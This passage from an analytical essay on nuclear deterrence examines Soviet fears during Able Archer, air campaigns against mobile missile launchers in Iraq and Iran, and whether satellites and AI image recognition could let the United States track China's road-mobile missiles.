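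His evidence about the leaders is strong. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to his attention. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet eavesdroppers monitored the channel NATO would have used to release its nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. The board notes that only a few Politburo members handled security questions, so a small group could have met separately. However, Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his sickbed.

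Miles is less convincing about the armed forces. He suggests that the alerts were partly meant to remind Washington that the Soviet Union was ready to respond. According to the board, however, commanders ordered many of the measures in secret to avoid American detection, so those measures could not have served as a reminder. Miles also argues that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. This argument fails if the board is right that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by 11 November, the last day of the exercise.

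The testimony conflicts too. Sergei Akhromeyev, the deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent. The board cites a report that he called war "imminent" in 1984. That report is hearsay, and Akhromeyev had a reputation to protect when he made the later denial. The KGB's archives might help settle the matter, but they have never been generally open to historians.

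The evidence best fits the view that Soviet commanders who could not rule out an attack were taking precautions. It does not support the popular story that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a nuclear strike.

### What the fear changed

Able Archer is therefore poor evidence that a vulnerable country will strike first, though the years around it offer better evidence that one will prepare to fire faster. Before 1980, Soviet submarines on duty had to be able to launch their missiles within four hours of an order. This limit fell to three hours by October 1980 and to 20 minutes by the middle of the decade. A secret agreement in 1981 let Moscow send Warsaw Pact forces to war without consulting its allies. These changes made it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation but also left less time to discover a mistake.

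The Soviet Union also responded in safer ways, such as by moving more of its strategic forces onto mobile, highly survivable platforms. The board expected the share on such platforms to rise from 25 percent in 1979 to 75 percent by the late 1990s. Fear of American technology was only one cause of the tension. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's military build-up and the failing health of Soviet leaders also contributed, and nobody can separate their effects.

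The reciprocal fear that Schelling described had little chance to develop in November 1983, partly because the Americans saw so little of what Soviet forces were doing. With today's satellites and recognition software, they might have spotted within hours the Soviet helicopters that were moving nuclear weapons. Officers who knew about Soviet fears could have taken this as a precaution and paused the exercise, but officers who knew as little as Perroots did might have put their own forces on alert, which Moscow would have read as the sign of an attack it was looking for.

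## Hunting missile launchers in war, from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2026

No country has tried to destroy a nuclear power's mobile launchers in a war. The closest evidence comes from three air campaigns against launchers carrying conventional missiles. An American-led coalition hunted them in Iraq in 1991, Israel did so in Iran in June 2025, and the United States and Israel did so there together in 2026. The coalition may not have destroyed a single mobile launcher. The attackers in Iran destroyed many, but Iran was still firing missiles late in both wars. Estimates of the share of Iran's launchers that survived the 2026 war range from about 30 to 70 percent.

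### The Scud hunt in Iraq

Iraq fired modified Scuds, a type of Soviet ballistic missile, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The missiles were too inaccurate to matter much militarily, but coalition leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and Arab countries would then leave the coalition.

The coalition had prepared poorly for the hunt. According to the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, American analysts understood Iraq's fixed launch sites but did not know how many mobile launchers it had or where they were. Iraq dispersed its mobile launchers before the war, and the fixed sites the coalition bombed on the first night were decoys. Iraqi crews had also learned to set up and fire in less than half an hour, compared with up to 90 minutes for Soviet crews.

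Coalition aircraft controlled the sky and circled over likely launch areas, while British and American special forces searched on the ground. Launchers looked almost the same as ordinary lorries on the aircraft's radar and infrared sensors. Pilots sighted mobile launchers 42 times but located them well enough to attack only eight times. When a British ground team found a target, aircraft took 50 minutes or more to bomb it. A launcher could be five miles from its firing point within ten minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

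The coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Scud launchers, but nobody has confirmed that it destroyed a mobile one. UN inspectors who worked in Iraq after the war found no hard evidence that it had. Many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

Iraq's missile fire still fell sharply, from an average of five missiles a day in the first ten days to one a day in the remaining 33. The U.S. Department of Defense (1996) attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt. Crews that are busy hiding fire less often, even if they lose no launchers. According to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*, the rate rose again in the last week, when a Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Because missile fire can fall by 80 percent without a single confirmed kill, a fall does not prove that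 launchers are being destroyed, even when governments cite it as proof of success.

### Is 1991 a fair guide?

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green call the usual lesson of the 1991 missile hunt in Iraq a myth. They give five reasons, some stronger than others, why a hunt for nuclear launchers would go differently.

Their best reason is that before the war, the coalition had not identified the surveyed launch sites and hiding places that Iraqi crews used. By contrast, the United States had spent years studying how Soviet mobile missiles deployed, and would presumably do the same with any nuclear rival.

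Long and Green also point out that Iraqi crews received orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. They doubt that a nuclear power would accept such slow communications, since an attack could cut its crews off completely. Their argument is persuasive for a force that has to fire within minutes. But a government that feared interception more than delay might accept the Iraqi method, because even retaliation that comes a day late can deter an attack.

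A third difference is that a Scud weighs less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, so it can use more roads and is easier to hide. The 1991 hunt for Scuds is therefore a poor guide to hunting intercontinental missiles, but some shorter-range nuclear missiles are no bigger than a Scud.

Long and Green add that a nuclear missile would arrive much sooner than a fighter-bomber and would not need an exact location. But it would still need an approximate one, and for most of the war the coalition did not know which part of the desert to search. The search area in western Iraq alone was about 29,000 square miles.

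Finally, American pilots had little reason to take risks because the Scuds could not reach the United States. Israelis complained during the war that the pilots were too cautious. Bolder flying might have turned more of the 42 sightings into attacks, but pilots would still have had trouble telling a launcher from a fuel truck.

For these reasons, the 1991 hunt for launchers in Iraq is a fair guide only to what happens when an attacker has not prepared. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 tested what a well-prepared attacker could do.

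### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel had been weakening Iran's air defences since the two countries first exchanged strikes in 2024. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, says the defences' failure in June 2025 had been developing for more than a year. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel also spent years gathering intelligence on Iran's forces and smuggled attack drones into the country.

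The campaign began before dawn on 13 June, when about 200 fighters attacked more than 100 targets. The first strikes killed the commander of Iran's missile and drone forces and several of his deputies. FPRI's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the 12 days that followed. Israel lost no manned aircraft, and its armed drones stayed over the relevant parts of Iran throughout. They found and struck many mobile launchers, some shortly before they were due to fire. The coalition had no such constant drone coverage in 1991, and its aircraft often arrived after the launcher had gone.

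By the fourth day, Israel said it had destroyed 120 launchers, or a third of Iran's force. Israeli media later put the total at 150 to 200, according to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*. No outside body has confirmed either figure, but Israel published videos of many of the strikes, and most of the videos seemed to show launchers still carrying unfired missiles. The newsletter article *Race to the Bottom* calls this arguably the first air campaign to destroy enemy launchers in large numbers. That seems right, even if Israel's count is too high.

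Iran fired 120 missiles on the second day and 22 on the last, a fall of 82 percent. Destroyed launchers explain only part of this. If Iran started with 360 launchers, as Israel's figure of "a third" implies, then losing 150 to 200 would have left it with 44 to 58 percent of them, and the surviving launchers must have been firing less than half as often as before.

Israel was suppressing those launchers as well as destroying others. Crews could not safely leave their tunnels while drones were overhead, and Israel bombed the engineering vehicles that Iran was using to restore damaged launch sites. Iran had also lost commanders who could have organised large salvos, and it may have chosen to save missiles in case the war went on. The BESA Center, an Israeli institute, says it is impossible to assess how many launches the hunt prevented.

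On the night of 15–16 June, Iran fired about 65 missiles and the Israeli air force struck 20 others before launch, according to Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025). If both numbers are right, Israel stopped roughly a quarter of the missiles that crews were preparing to fire that night. That share is remarkable by the standards of 1991, although most of the missiles were still launched.

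Israel's later figures also cast some doubt on the count. When war resumed eight months later, Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers. If only 160 to 210 had survived June, Iran would have had to build, repair or dig out at least 260 by then. Iran may have done some of that, but Israel had probably also undercounted Iran's launchers in 2025, overcounted its own kills, or changed its definition of a launcher.

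### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel bombed Iran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran had learned from the previous year, and it hid launchers in barns and thickets and under bridges and trained their crews to work largely on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that dispersed command allowed Iran to keep fighting despite heavy losses.

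The attackers still had the advantage once a launcher moved. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes crews sheltering in deep tunnels under mountains, then coming out to fire beneath waiting drones. Satellites could detect the heat of a launch and direct aircraft to the site. The lorries that had to keep bringing missiles gave away other launchers. One specialist in Iranian missiles guessed that crews had a life expectancy of days.

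Missile fire again fell quickly. Iran launched 428 ballistic missiles on the first day and 24 eleven days later, a fall of 94 percent, according to figures from JINSA, a Washington think tank, in The Common Sense's *How America and Israel are Dismantling Iran's Missile Arsenal*. JINSA took this as a sign that Iran was running short of launchers. But The Jerusalem Post reported that fire at the United Arab Emirates, after dropping from as many as 165 missiles on the first day to seven on 5 March, rose to 15 on one day later that month. The low numbers were also partly Iran's choice, because it was saving its missiles and sending more drones.

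Israel's early claims of launchers destroyed were high. By 9 March, it said it had destroyed more than 300. By the sixteenth day, it reported that 70 percent were disabled, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers still intact* repeats another Israeli estimate from March, that 60 percent of 470 launchers had been destroyed or disabled.

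American estimates were lower. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that US intelligence thought about half of the launchers were intact, possibly including some that bombing had buried. After the ceasefire, US officials told reporters that Iran had lost the use of more than half but could repair or recover some of them, according to Israel Hayom (2026). Classified assessments from early May found that Iran still fielded about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

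Much of the disagreement comes from counting buried launchers as lost. The Pentagon had few bombs that could reach deep tunnels and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea, so it sealed many tunnel entrances instead, which put the launchers inside out of action only while the entrances stayed blocked. Reopening tunnels may not explain the whole recovery, however. If the April estimate already counted buried launchers as intact, reopening tunnels could not have raised it from 50 to 70 percent, so Iran must have repaired launchers or the agencies must have changed their method.

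Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, told the Senate that the reports of Iran's surviving missile force were "not accurate" but gave no figure. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from the think tank FDD, estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers, but says that nobody outside government knows how many were destroyed and how many were only inaccessible. FDD favours further strikes on Iran's missile force, the Trump administration wanted the war to look like a triumph, and the anonymous officials may have had motives too. It seems most likely that Iran lost between 30 and 50 percent of its launchers.

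Estimates from November 2026, eight months after the war began, cover missiles rather than launchers. US intelligence has low confidence in its estimate that Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, even though the United States and Israel flew over the country for more than a month. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) adds that Iran is making up to 50 more a month, roughly half its prewar rate, and has released footage of launchers in a tunnel complex that may or may not be new.

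### What AI contributed

American forces used Maven to select targets throughout the 2026 war, but there is little public evidence that AI helped find particular launchers. Accounts of the hunt mostly credit drones, satellites and prewar intelligence about where Iran stored and dispersed its launchers. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* reports that security experts believe AI-assisted analysis has greatly shortened the time between detecting a launcher and striking it. Their view is plausible, but it is about modern war in general rather than what happened in Iran.

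The timing of the losses suggests that speed soon stopped being the main constraint. By the fourteenth day, the United States and Israel had struck more than 15,000 targets of all kinds. Yet Israel's estimate of launchers destroyed had barely changed during a week of intensive bombing, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). The attackers had probably destroyed the easiest targets first. Faster image analysis would not have helped much against launchers that stayed inside a mountain, where sensors could not detect them.

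### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In June 2025, Ukraine damaged Russia's nuclear-capable bomber force without controlling the air or searching for hidden targets. Its security service spent 18 months planning Operation Spider Web, then hid small attack drones in cargo trucks and launched them at Russian bomber bases. CSIS says the drones successfully targeted 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. It cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The share is high partly because so few of the bombers were in working order.

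The bombers were parked in the open at known airfields, so Ukraine had little need for AI to find them. The hard part was getting the drones close without Russian security noticing. An AI lead would not have helped much with that, and guards, shelters and truck inspections would have been a better defence than camouflage.

The attack also did not target Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines, so it could not have prevented Russian retaliation. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The same operation would be far more dangerous against a country that relied on a few bombers. Israel's use of smuggled drones suggests that infiltration could also help against mobile launchers, but only if the infiltrators knew where the launchers were going to be.

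### What changes when the missiles are nuclear

The number of missiles Iran fired at the start of each war is the most important figure for judging a disarming strike. In 2025 Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, even though Israel had surprised it and killed its commanders. In 2026 it launched 428 on the first day. If even a few of those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the number of launchers destroyed later in the war would hardly have mattered.

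The campaigns are more encouraging for damage limitation. Israel claims its opening attack prevented Iran from firing a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. If that is true, and the 150 missiles in the first two waves were what remained of the plan, the attack cut the barrage by 85 percent. But it probably only delayed some of the other 850 missiles, and Iran fired many of those on later nights.

Israel's highest claim was that 70 percent of the launchers were disabled after 16 days. Even that success rate would not make a nuclear first strike attractive. Against 100 nuclear launchers with one warhead each, it would leave 30 warheads, and a nuclear power would not wait 16 days to retaliate. In the simple threshold model, an attacker facing those 30 warheads should strike first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 30 percent, or above about 69 percent if the first few warheads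 cause most of the harm.

A nuclear attack would differ from the Iranian campaigns in ways that help each side. Nuclear weapons could destroy many bases that conventional bombs only blocked, so the attacker would not have to ration the few bombs that can reach deep tunnels, and launchers that had not left their bases would be in much more danger than Iran's were. But Iran's crews had to come out repeatedly to keep fighting, and every launch showed the attackers where to look. A nuclear force kept for retaliation can stay hidden until it receives an order, and its launches reveal its position only when the missiles are already on their way.

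Suppression is also worth much less against nuclear weapons. Blocking a tunnel for a month is useful in a conventional war because it reduces the number of missiles that land during the fighting, but a nuclear launcher that crews dig out a month later can still destroy a city. The attacker would have to know where every entrance was and keep them all blocked until the war ended.

Drones were able to catch Iranian crews leaving their tunnels because Iran's air defences had failed. Even then, the attackers' control of the air was uneven, and The War Zone noted that they had left eastern Iran largely untouched. Russia did worse over Ukraine in 2022. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* describes how Russia gained control of the air in several places but had lost it by the ninth day of the invasion, after Ukraine partly rebuilt its defences. An attacker that could not keep drones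 over a nuclear rival would have to rely mostly on satellites, and the first American satellites dedicated to tracking ground vehicles will not launch before 2028.

An attacker could try to destroy the air defences first, as Israel did over more than a year. A nuclear power attacked this way would have good reason to think its launchers were next, and plenty of time to move them, build more, or give their crews permission to fire.

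## Whether the United States could find China's mobile missiles

China relies partly on road-mobile missiles to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the United States is the country best equipped to hunt for them. Studies of radar satellites find that launchers could evade the satellites with cheap countermeasures, while studies of a whole American attack find that few Chinese missiles would survive it. Both findings can be right, because China keeps its launchers at fixed bases in peacetime, where they are much easier to find than on the road.

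### A launcher on an ordinary road

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University in Beijing asked whether mobility would guarantee that China could retaliate. His example was the DF-31, a missile that China was then developing. He assumed that China would have about 20 of them and no effective system for detecting an incoming attack.

Li estimated from photographs that the DF-31 and its vehicle together weigh about 56 tonnes, roughly half as much as the Soviet SS-25 and its vehicle, and just within the limit for standard Chinese roads. He suspected that Chinese designers had given up some range and explosive power to make the missile light enough.

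He first assumed that the United States knew where every launcher was when it attacked. Missiles from American submarines 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in 14 minutes. Covering every road a launcher could have reached by then would take two to four warheads per launcher if it drove at 20 kilometres an hour, and eight to 16 if it drove at 40. The United States could spare several hundred warheads for 20 launchers, so driving away would not save them. More launchers would help, since covering 100 of them at the higher speed would take 800 to 1,600 warheads.

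The launchers' survival therefore depended on hiding. Li tested whether they could hide from a system of 21 moving-target radar satellites that the United States planned but never deployed. Each satellite would have had a given place in view for about 13 minutes before another took over.

Even with a satellite in position, the radar would often miss the launcher. Li calculated that it would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher if buildings or hills stood beside the road, and almost no chance if rows of trees did. The radar detects only movement towards or away from it, so a launcher driving across its line of sight would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar might then follow a different lorry. A flat-sided cover could also reflect radar signals away from the satellite. Cutting the launcher's radar reflection to a fiftieth would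 raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200.

Li concluded that neither country could be confident of the outcome. His one-in-four figures come from examples of particular roads and are not estimates for China as a whole. He acknowledged that several satellites watching the same place would do better than one, because one of them might have a good angle.

### Twenty unseen minutes

Short gaps in coverage matter because the area to search grows with the square of the time the launcher goes unseen. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher covers 13.3 kilometres in 20 minutes. If it could drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the radius is 26.7 kilometres and the area is about 2,230 square kilometres, four times as large.

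Roads reduce the area to search. Li put the average density of standard roads in China at 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, so the first circle would contain about 95 kilometres of road and the second about 380. In a valley with only one road, the launcher must be somewhere along a 27-kilometre stretch after 20 minutes and a 53-kilometre stretch after 40, so doubling the gap only doubles the length of road to search.

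Rough terrain also slows the launcher. The speed limit on the lowest grade of standard road in uneven terrain is 20 kilometres an hour, which reduces the 20-minute circle to 140 square kilometres. But the mountains that confine a launcher to one slow road also block the radar's view of it.

The launcher can also keep moving while the attacking missile is in flight. If it goes unseen for 20 minutes before launch and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher has 50 minutes to move and could be anywhere in an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. An attacker could avoid this problem by sending the launcher's new position to the missile during its flight. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with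 the signal or even divert the warhead.

### The price of continuous coverage

Satellites with ordinary cameras cannot watch the ground continuously, because darkness or cloud hides it about 70 percent of the time. Radar works through both. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, examines how many radar satellites it would take to track mobile launchers, what the satellites would cost and how easily an opponent could defeat them.

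MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and simulated each one many times to find how often it would detect a launcher. He also modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about a launcher's position would grow and how many warheads it would take to cover the possible area. He found that tracking would require 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system, so he thought it unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

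His cost estimate is the part most likely to go out of date. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 design for 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each can search only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one, but 2,100 of them would match the total capacity of the 21 for roughly $10 billion to $21 billion, before launch and operating costs. A constellation of that size is plausible, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit by April 2024.

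This comparison assumes that many small radars can replace a few large ones, which may not be true for the difficult task of distinguishing a slow lorry from the ground around it. Still, China can no longer count on the expense of radar to protect its launchers.

The countermeasures should remain an obstacle for longer than cost does. In the talk *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that most writing on the subject assumes crews will operate their launchers badly. He thought simple changes in how crews operate would make the missiles survivable, even against several kinds of sensor working together. His conclusion therefore depends on crew discipline as well as physics.

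In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) takes the opposite view. He agrees that no single technology will find the launchers, but expects a combination of satellites, drones, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants to track them much better. AI would direct these sources and connect what they find.

Israel's campaign in Iran supports Bracken on one point, because years of spying helped Israel in ways that no satellite could have. A hacked phone might reveal a launcher hidden under trees. But Israel also had drones over Iran throughout the campaign, and the United States could not expect to keep drones over China.

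### How many missiles would survive

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020) estimated how much of China's nuclear force would survive a first strike. He applied a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in any of them. China's leaders, optimists in Press's terms, nevertheless behaved as though their weapons deterred an attack, so Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

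After Israel's campaign of June 2025, CSIS used Wu's model to simulate an American attack on China's present force and on a possible force in 2035. The model assumes that in a crisis China would send its mobile missiles to underground sites away from their bases, and that American sensors would have several chances to detect them. Very few of the missiles would survive an attack in peacetime, before they had dispersed, but markedly more would survive if they had already dispersed on high alert.

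Even if China's launchers were on high alert, the attack would leave at most 22 of them in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. This result assumes that American surveillance keeps improving, that China is cautious about how many of its warheads will work, and that every missile brigade now in service or in development has all its launchers.

CSIS expects that none of China's silo missiles would survive an attack today, and that no more than two or three would survive one in 2035, even if China fills its new silos with missiles that already carry warheads. China could save many more by launching them on warning, but that would require a mature procedure for doing so and a better warning system than it has now.

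Thirty 425-kiloton warheads would devastate American cities, though some advocates of missile defence hope to intercept an attack of that size. If 600 Chinese warheads could reach the United States by then, and thirty survived an American first strike, the American threshold for striking first would be 5 percent, or about 40 percent if the first few warheads cause most of the harm.

CSIS derived the chances of detection from Wu's study instead of simulating satellites, so its simulation does not show that the United States can track launchers. If MacDonald is right about countermeasures, those chances are too high and more than 22 launchers would survive.

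CSIS also doubts that Washington could safely exploit its advantage. The United States would probably hold half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and an attack on China would use too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles could strike some of the targets instead, but a war over Taiwan might already have used them up, and they could not reach silos deep inside China.

The large difference between peacetime and high alert would also give Washington a reason to strike before the launchers dispersed. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites may create this temptation just by detecting crews preparing to leave their bases, without tracking the launchers continuously. According to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody knows how a rival would react. Li advised China to move its missiles occasionally in peacetime instead, partly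 to avoid sending a nuclear signal in a crisis.

### What AI could change

AI could help analysts miss fewer launchers, mistake fewer ordinary vehicles for launchers, and decide faster.

To follow a launcher, software has to keep recognising the same vehicle. Suppose a satellite images it every ten minutes, each error is independent, and a lost launcher stays lost. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, the chance of following the launcher for a whole day is about 24 percent. At 99.9 percent accuracy, that chance rises to about 87 percent. Even then, the chance of following all of 20 launchers for a day is only about 6 percent.

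False alarms may be a harder problem, because lorries are so common. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program that misclassified only 0.01 percent of other vehicles as launchers could produce about 100 false targets for each real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. Reducing that to one false target per launcher would require an error rate of 0.0001 percent.

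Programs can also report more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The US Air Force tested an experimental program trained to recognise a missile in pictures taken at a slant. On images of several missiles taken from almost straight overhead, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. The test became public in 2021 and newer software is probably better, but Chinese launchers disguised in wartime would also look different from the training pictures.

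Faster analysis would only modestly reduce the area where a launcher could be. Suppose a launcher goes unseen for 20 minutes before the last decision to fire, analysis takes another ten, and the missile flies for 30. In that hour, the launcher could move anywhere within an area of about 5,030 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area falls by 28 percent, to about 3,630 square kilometres. Eliminating the remaining minute of analysis would reduce it only slightly more.

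Software cannot detect what no sensor has recorded or make missiles fly faster. The main countermeasures Li and MacDonald discuss work before the image reaches a computer, so better image recognition would not defeat most of them.

### How the launchers could stay hidden

The simplest decoy is a vehicle that looks like a launcher. If China had four convincing decoys for every real launcher, an attacker that could not tell them apart would have to destroy five vehicles to be sure of destroying one missile. China can also make launchers look like ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile whose launcher would look like a common articulated lorry and weigh about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries. A disguised launcher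 would be harder to guard, however, because an armed escort would give it away.

Tunnels hide launchers from every sensor overhead, but bombs can block the entrances. American bombs blocked many of Iran's tunnel entrances in 2026. Outside the tunnels, crews can use netting that disguises a launcher's heat as well as its appearance. Li reported that China already had such netting.

Radio silence protects against satellites that locate transmitters. Commanders can use landlines, lasers or very short transmissions instead, though this slows communication somewhat. Fetter and Sankaran add that AI could generate false radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic, and that hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap.

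China could also attack the satellites, but destroying enough of a large constellation is difficult because the owner can launch replacements. Jamming the radars may be more practical. Either would be risky in a crisis because some American satellites support both conventional and nuclear forces, and Washington might take an attack on them as preparation for nuclear war.

Image-recognition software can also be fooled. Researchers have altered stop signs so that automated cars misread them. Fetter and Sankaran explain that a picture designed to fool one program often fools others trained by different people, and that researchers have made such pictures without seeing inside the program they wanted to fool. China might therefore be able to deceive American software without stealing it. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this kind of trick.

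Disguising a launcher is harder than altering a stop sign, because the disguise has to work from many angles and perhaps against radar and heat sensors as well. China would also not know for certain that it had worked. Fetter and Sankaran found no method that always succeeds, either for deceiving the software or for defending it. But the United States, as the attacker, would have less room for error. In 1991 engineers had to modify the software of the American Patriot missile-defence system 11 times before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, and they would not have time for such repeated changes in a nuclear attack.

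Analysts have long disagreed about whether AI helps more with finding things or hiding them. A 2019 essay in *War on the Rocks* suggested that deception might be AI's most important military use. The Australian defence paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) summed up AI's near-term value as "find and fool", because software is very good at picking objects out of clutter but is easy to mislead.

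*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and RAND colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at four contests that shape how militaries fight: hiding against finding, quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team considered what would happen if human brainpower were no longer a bottleneck. The team advised the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception and in fielding more weapons.

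The RAND team was writing about war in general and about American forces, so its advice is only indirect evidence about Chinese launchers. It suggests that a country with good AI may gain as much from using it to hide its own forces as from using it to find an enemy's. China could use the same methods to coordinate thousands of decoys or vary the movements of its launchers. Deception is also easier here than in most battles, because China would only need to save a few dozen warheads out of hundreds to prevent a disarming strike.

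### China's silos, warning satellites and alert levels

China has built missile silos as well as hiding missiles. Satellite images published in 2021 showed three silo fields in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, each with room for scores of missiles. *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) cites a 2024 SIPRI projection that China could have about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States by around 2030, though far fewer warheads. CSIS expects 350 new silos by the 2030s. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the US Defense Department already counts about 400 Chinese intercontinental missiles.

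Silos are an odd response to better surveillance, because anyone can find them in commercial satellite images, but they force an attacker to use more weapons. Attacking 350 silos with two warheads each would take 700 warheads, which could not also be used against the roads around mobile launchers. Silo missiles can also be ready to fire quickly, which is useful if China intends to launch on warning.

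Launching on warning would be a large change for China. Li described a Chinese exercise in which crews began moving, put warheads on their missiles five days later, and simulated a launch on the eighth day. In 2015 China still kept its roughly 250 warheads apart from its missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015), but some Chinese military writers were pressing for higher alert. CSIS's simulation assumes that half of China's intercontinental missiles will carry warheads in peacetime by 2035. China keeps one missile submarine on patrol at all times, presumably with warheads on board.

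CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. American rules require both satellites and ground radars to detect an attack before the president can launch silo missiles in response. If China adopts launch on warning before it has similar checks, it could have a false alarm like the Soviet one of September 1983. China's larger force would then be harder to destroy but more likely to be launched by mistake.

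### Why China is building more, and what it means in a crisis

Kakihara (2026) sorts the explanations for China's build-up into four groups: assured retaliation, a nuclear shield for regional operations, great-power politics, and reaction to American moves. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations about a crisis.

The case for assured retaliation draws on what Chinese strategists write. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found that most of them think China does not need as many weapons as the United States, so long as each country remains vulnerable to the other. They also say this mutual vulnerability allows China to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if the stronger country keeps improving its forces, the weaker one has to catch up. Bracken suggests that Beijing may be expanding because it understands how well AI could find its missiles.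 If so, the build-up is an early effect of a counterforce gap, but his only evidence is that the timing fits.

If this explanation is right, China would have good reason to raise its alert level early in a crisis, and American restraint could help. The United States has been unwilling to say whether it accepts mutual vulnerability with China. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who took this as a sign that something was seriously wrong in the relationship. Li warned in 2007 that China might put warheads on its mobile missiles if the United States claimed it could track them, even if the claim was exaggerated.

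Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, put more weight on China's fear that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons in a conventional war. They link it to changes in the regional balance of conventional forces and to new American nuclear weapons with lower explosive power. The most dangerous moment might then come well after fighting had begun. As with Russia's Iskander launchers, some of China's regional missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so Beijing could mistake American attacks on them for attacks on its nuclear forces.

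Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, attributes China's nuclear build-up more to politics than to technical worries about whether its arsenal would survive an attack. Chinese officials have increasingly said that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons. If Zhao is right, limits on American satellites would do little to slow the build-up. A government that wanted missiles mainly for political reasons would also have less reason to launch them on an uncertain warning, though its officers might still adopt risky procedures once they had the missiles.

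If China wants a nuclear shield, its aim is to discourage the United States from intervening in a conventional war, most likely over Taiwan. A more secure force would give both countries less reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, but it might also make China more willing to start a crisis. Some American analysts fear that China is going further and seeking superiority. CSIS calls that far-fetched, and by its own numbers China can expect only about 30 warheads to survive, which is far from superiority.

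Survival seems the best single explanation, because it accounts for the mobile missiles, the warning satellites and the larger numbers. It explains the silos less well, unless China means to launch on warning or to use up the attacker's warheads.

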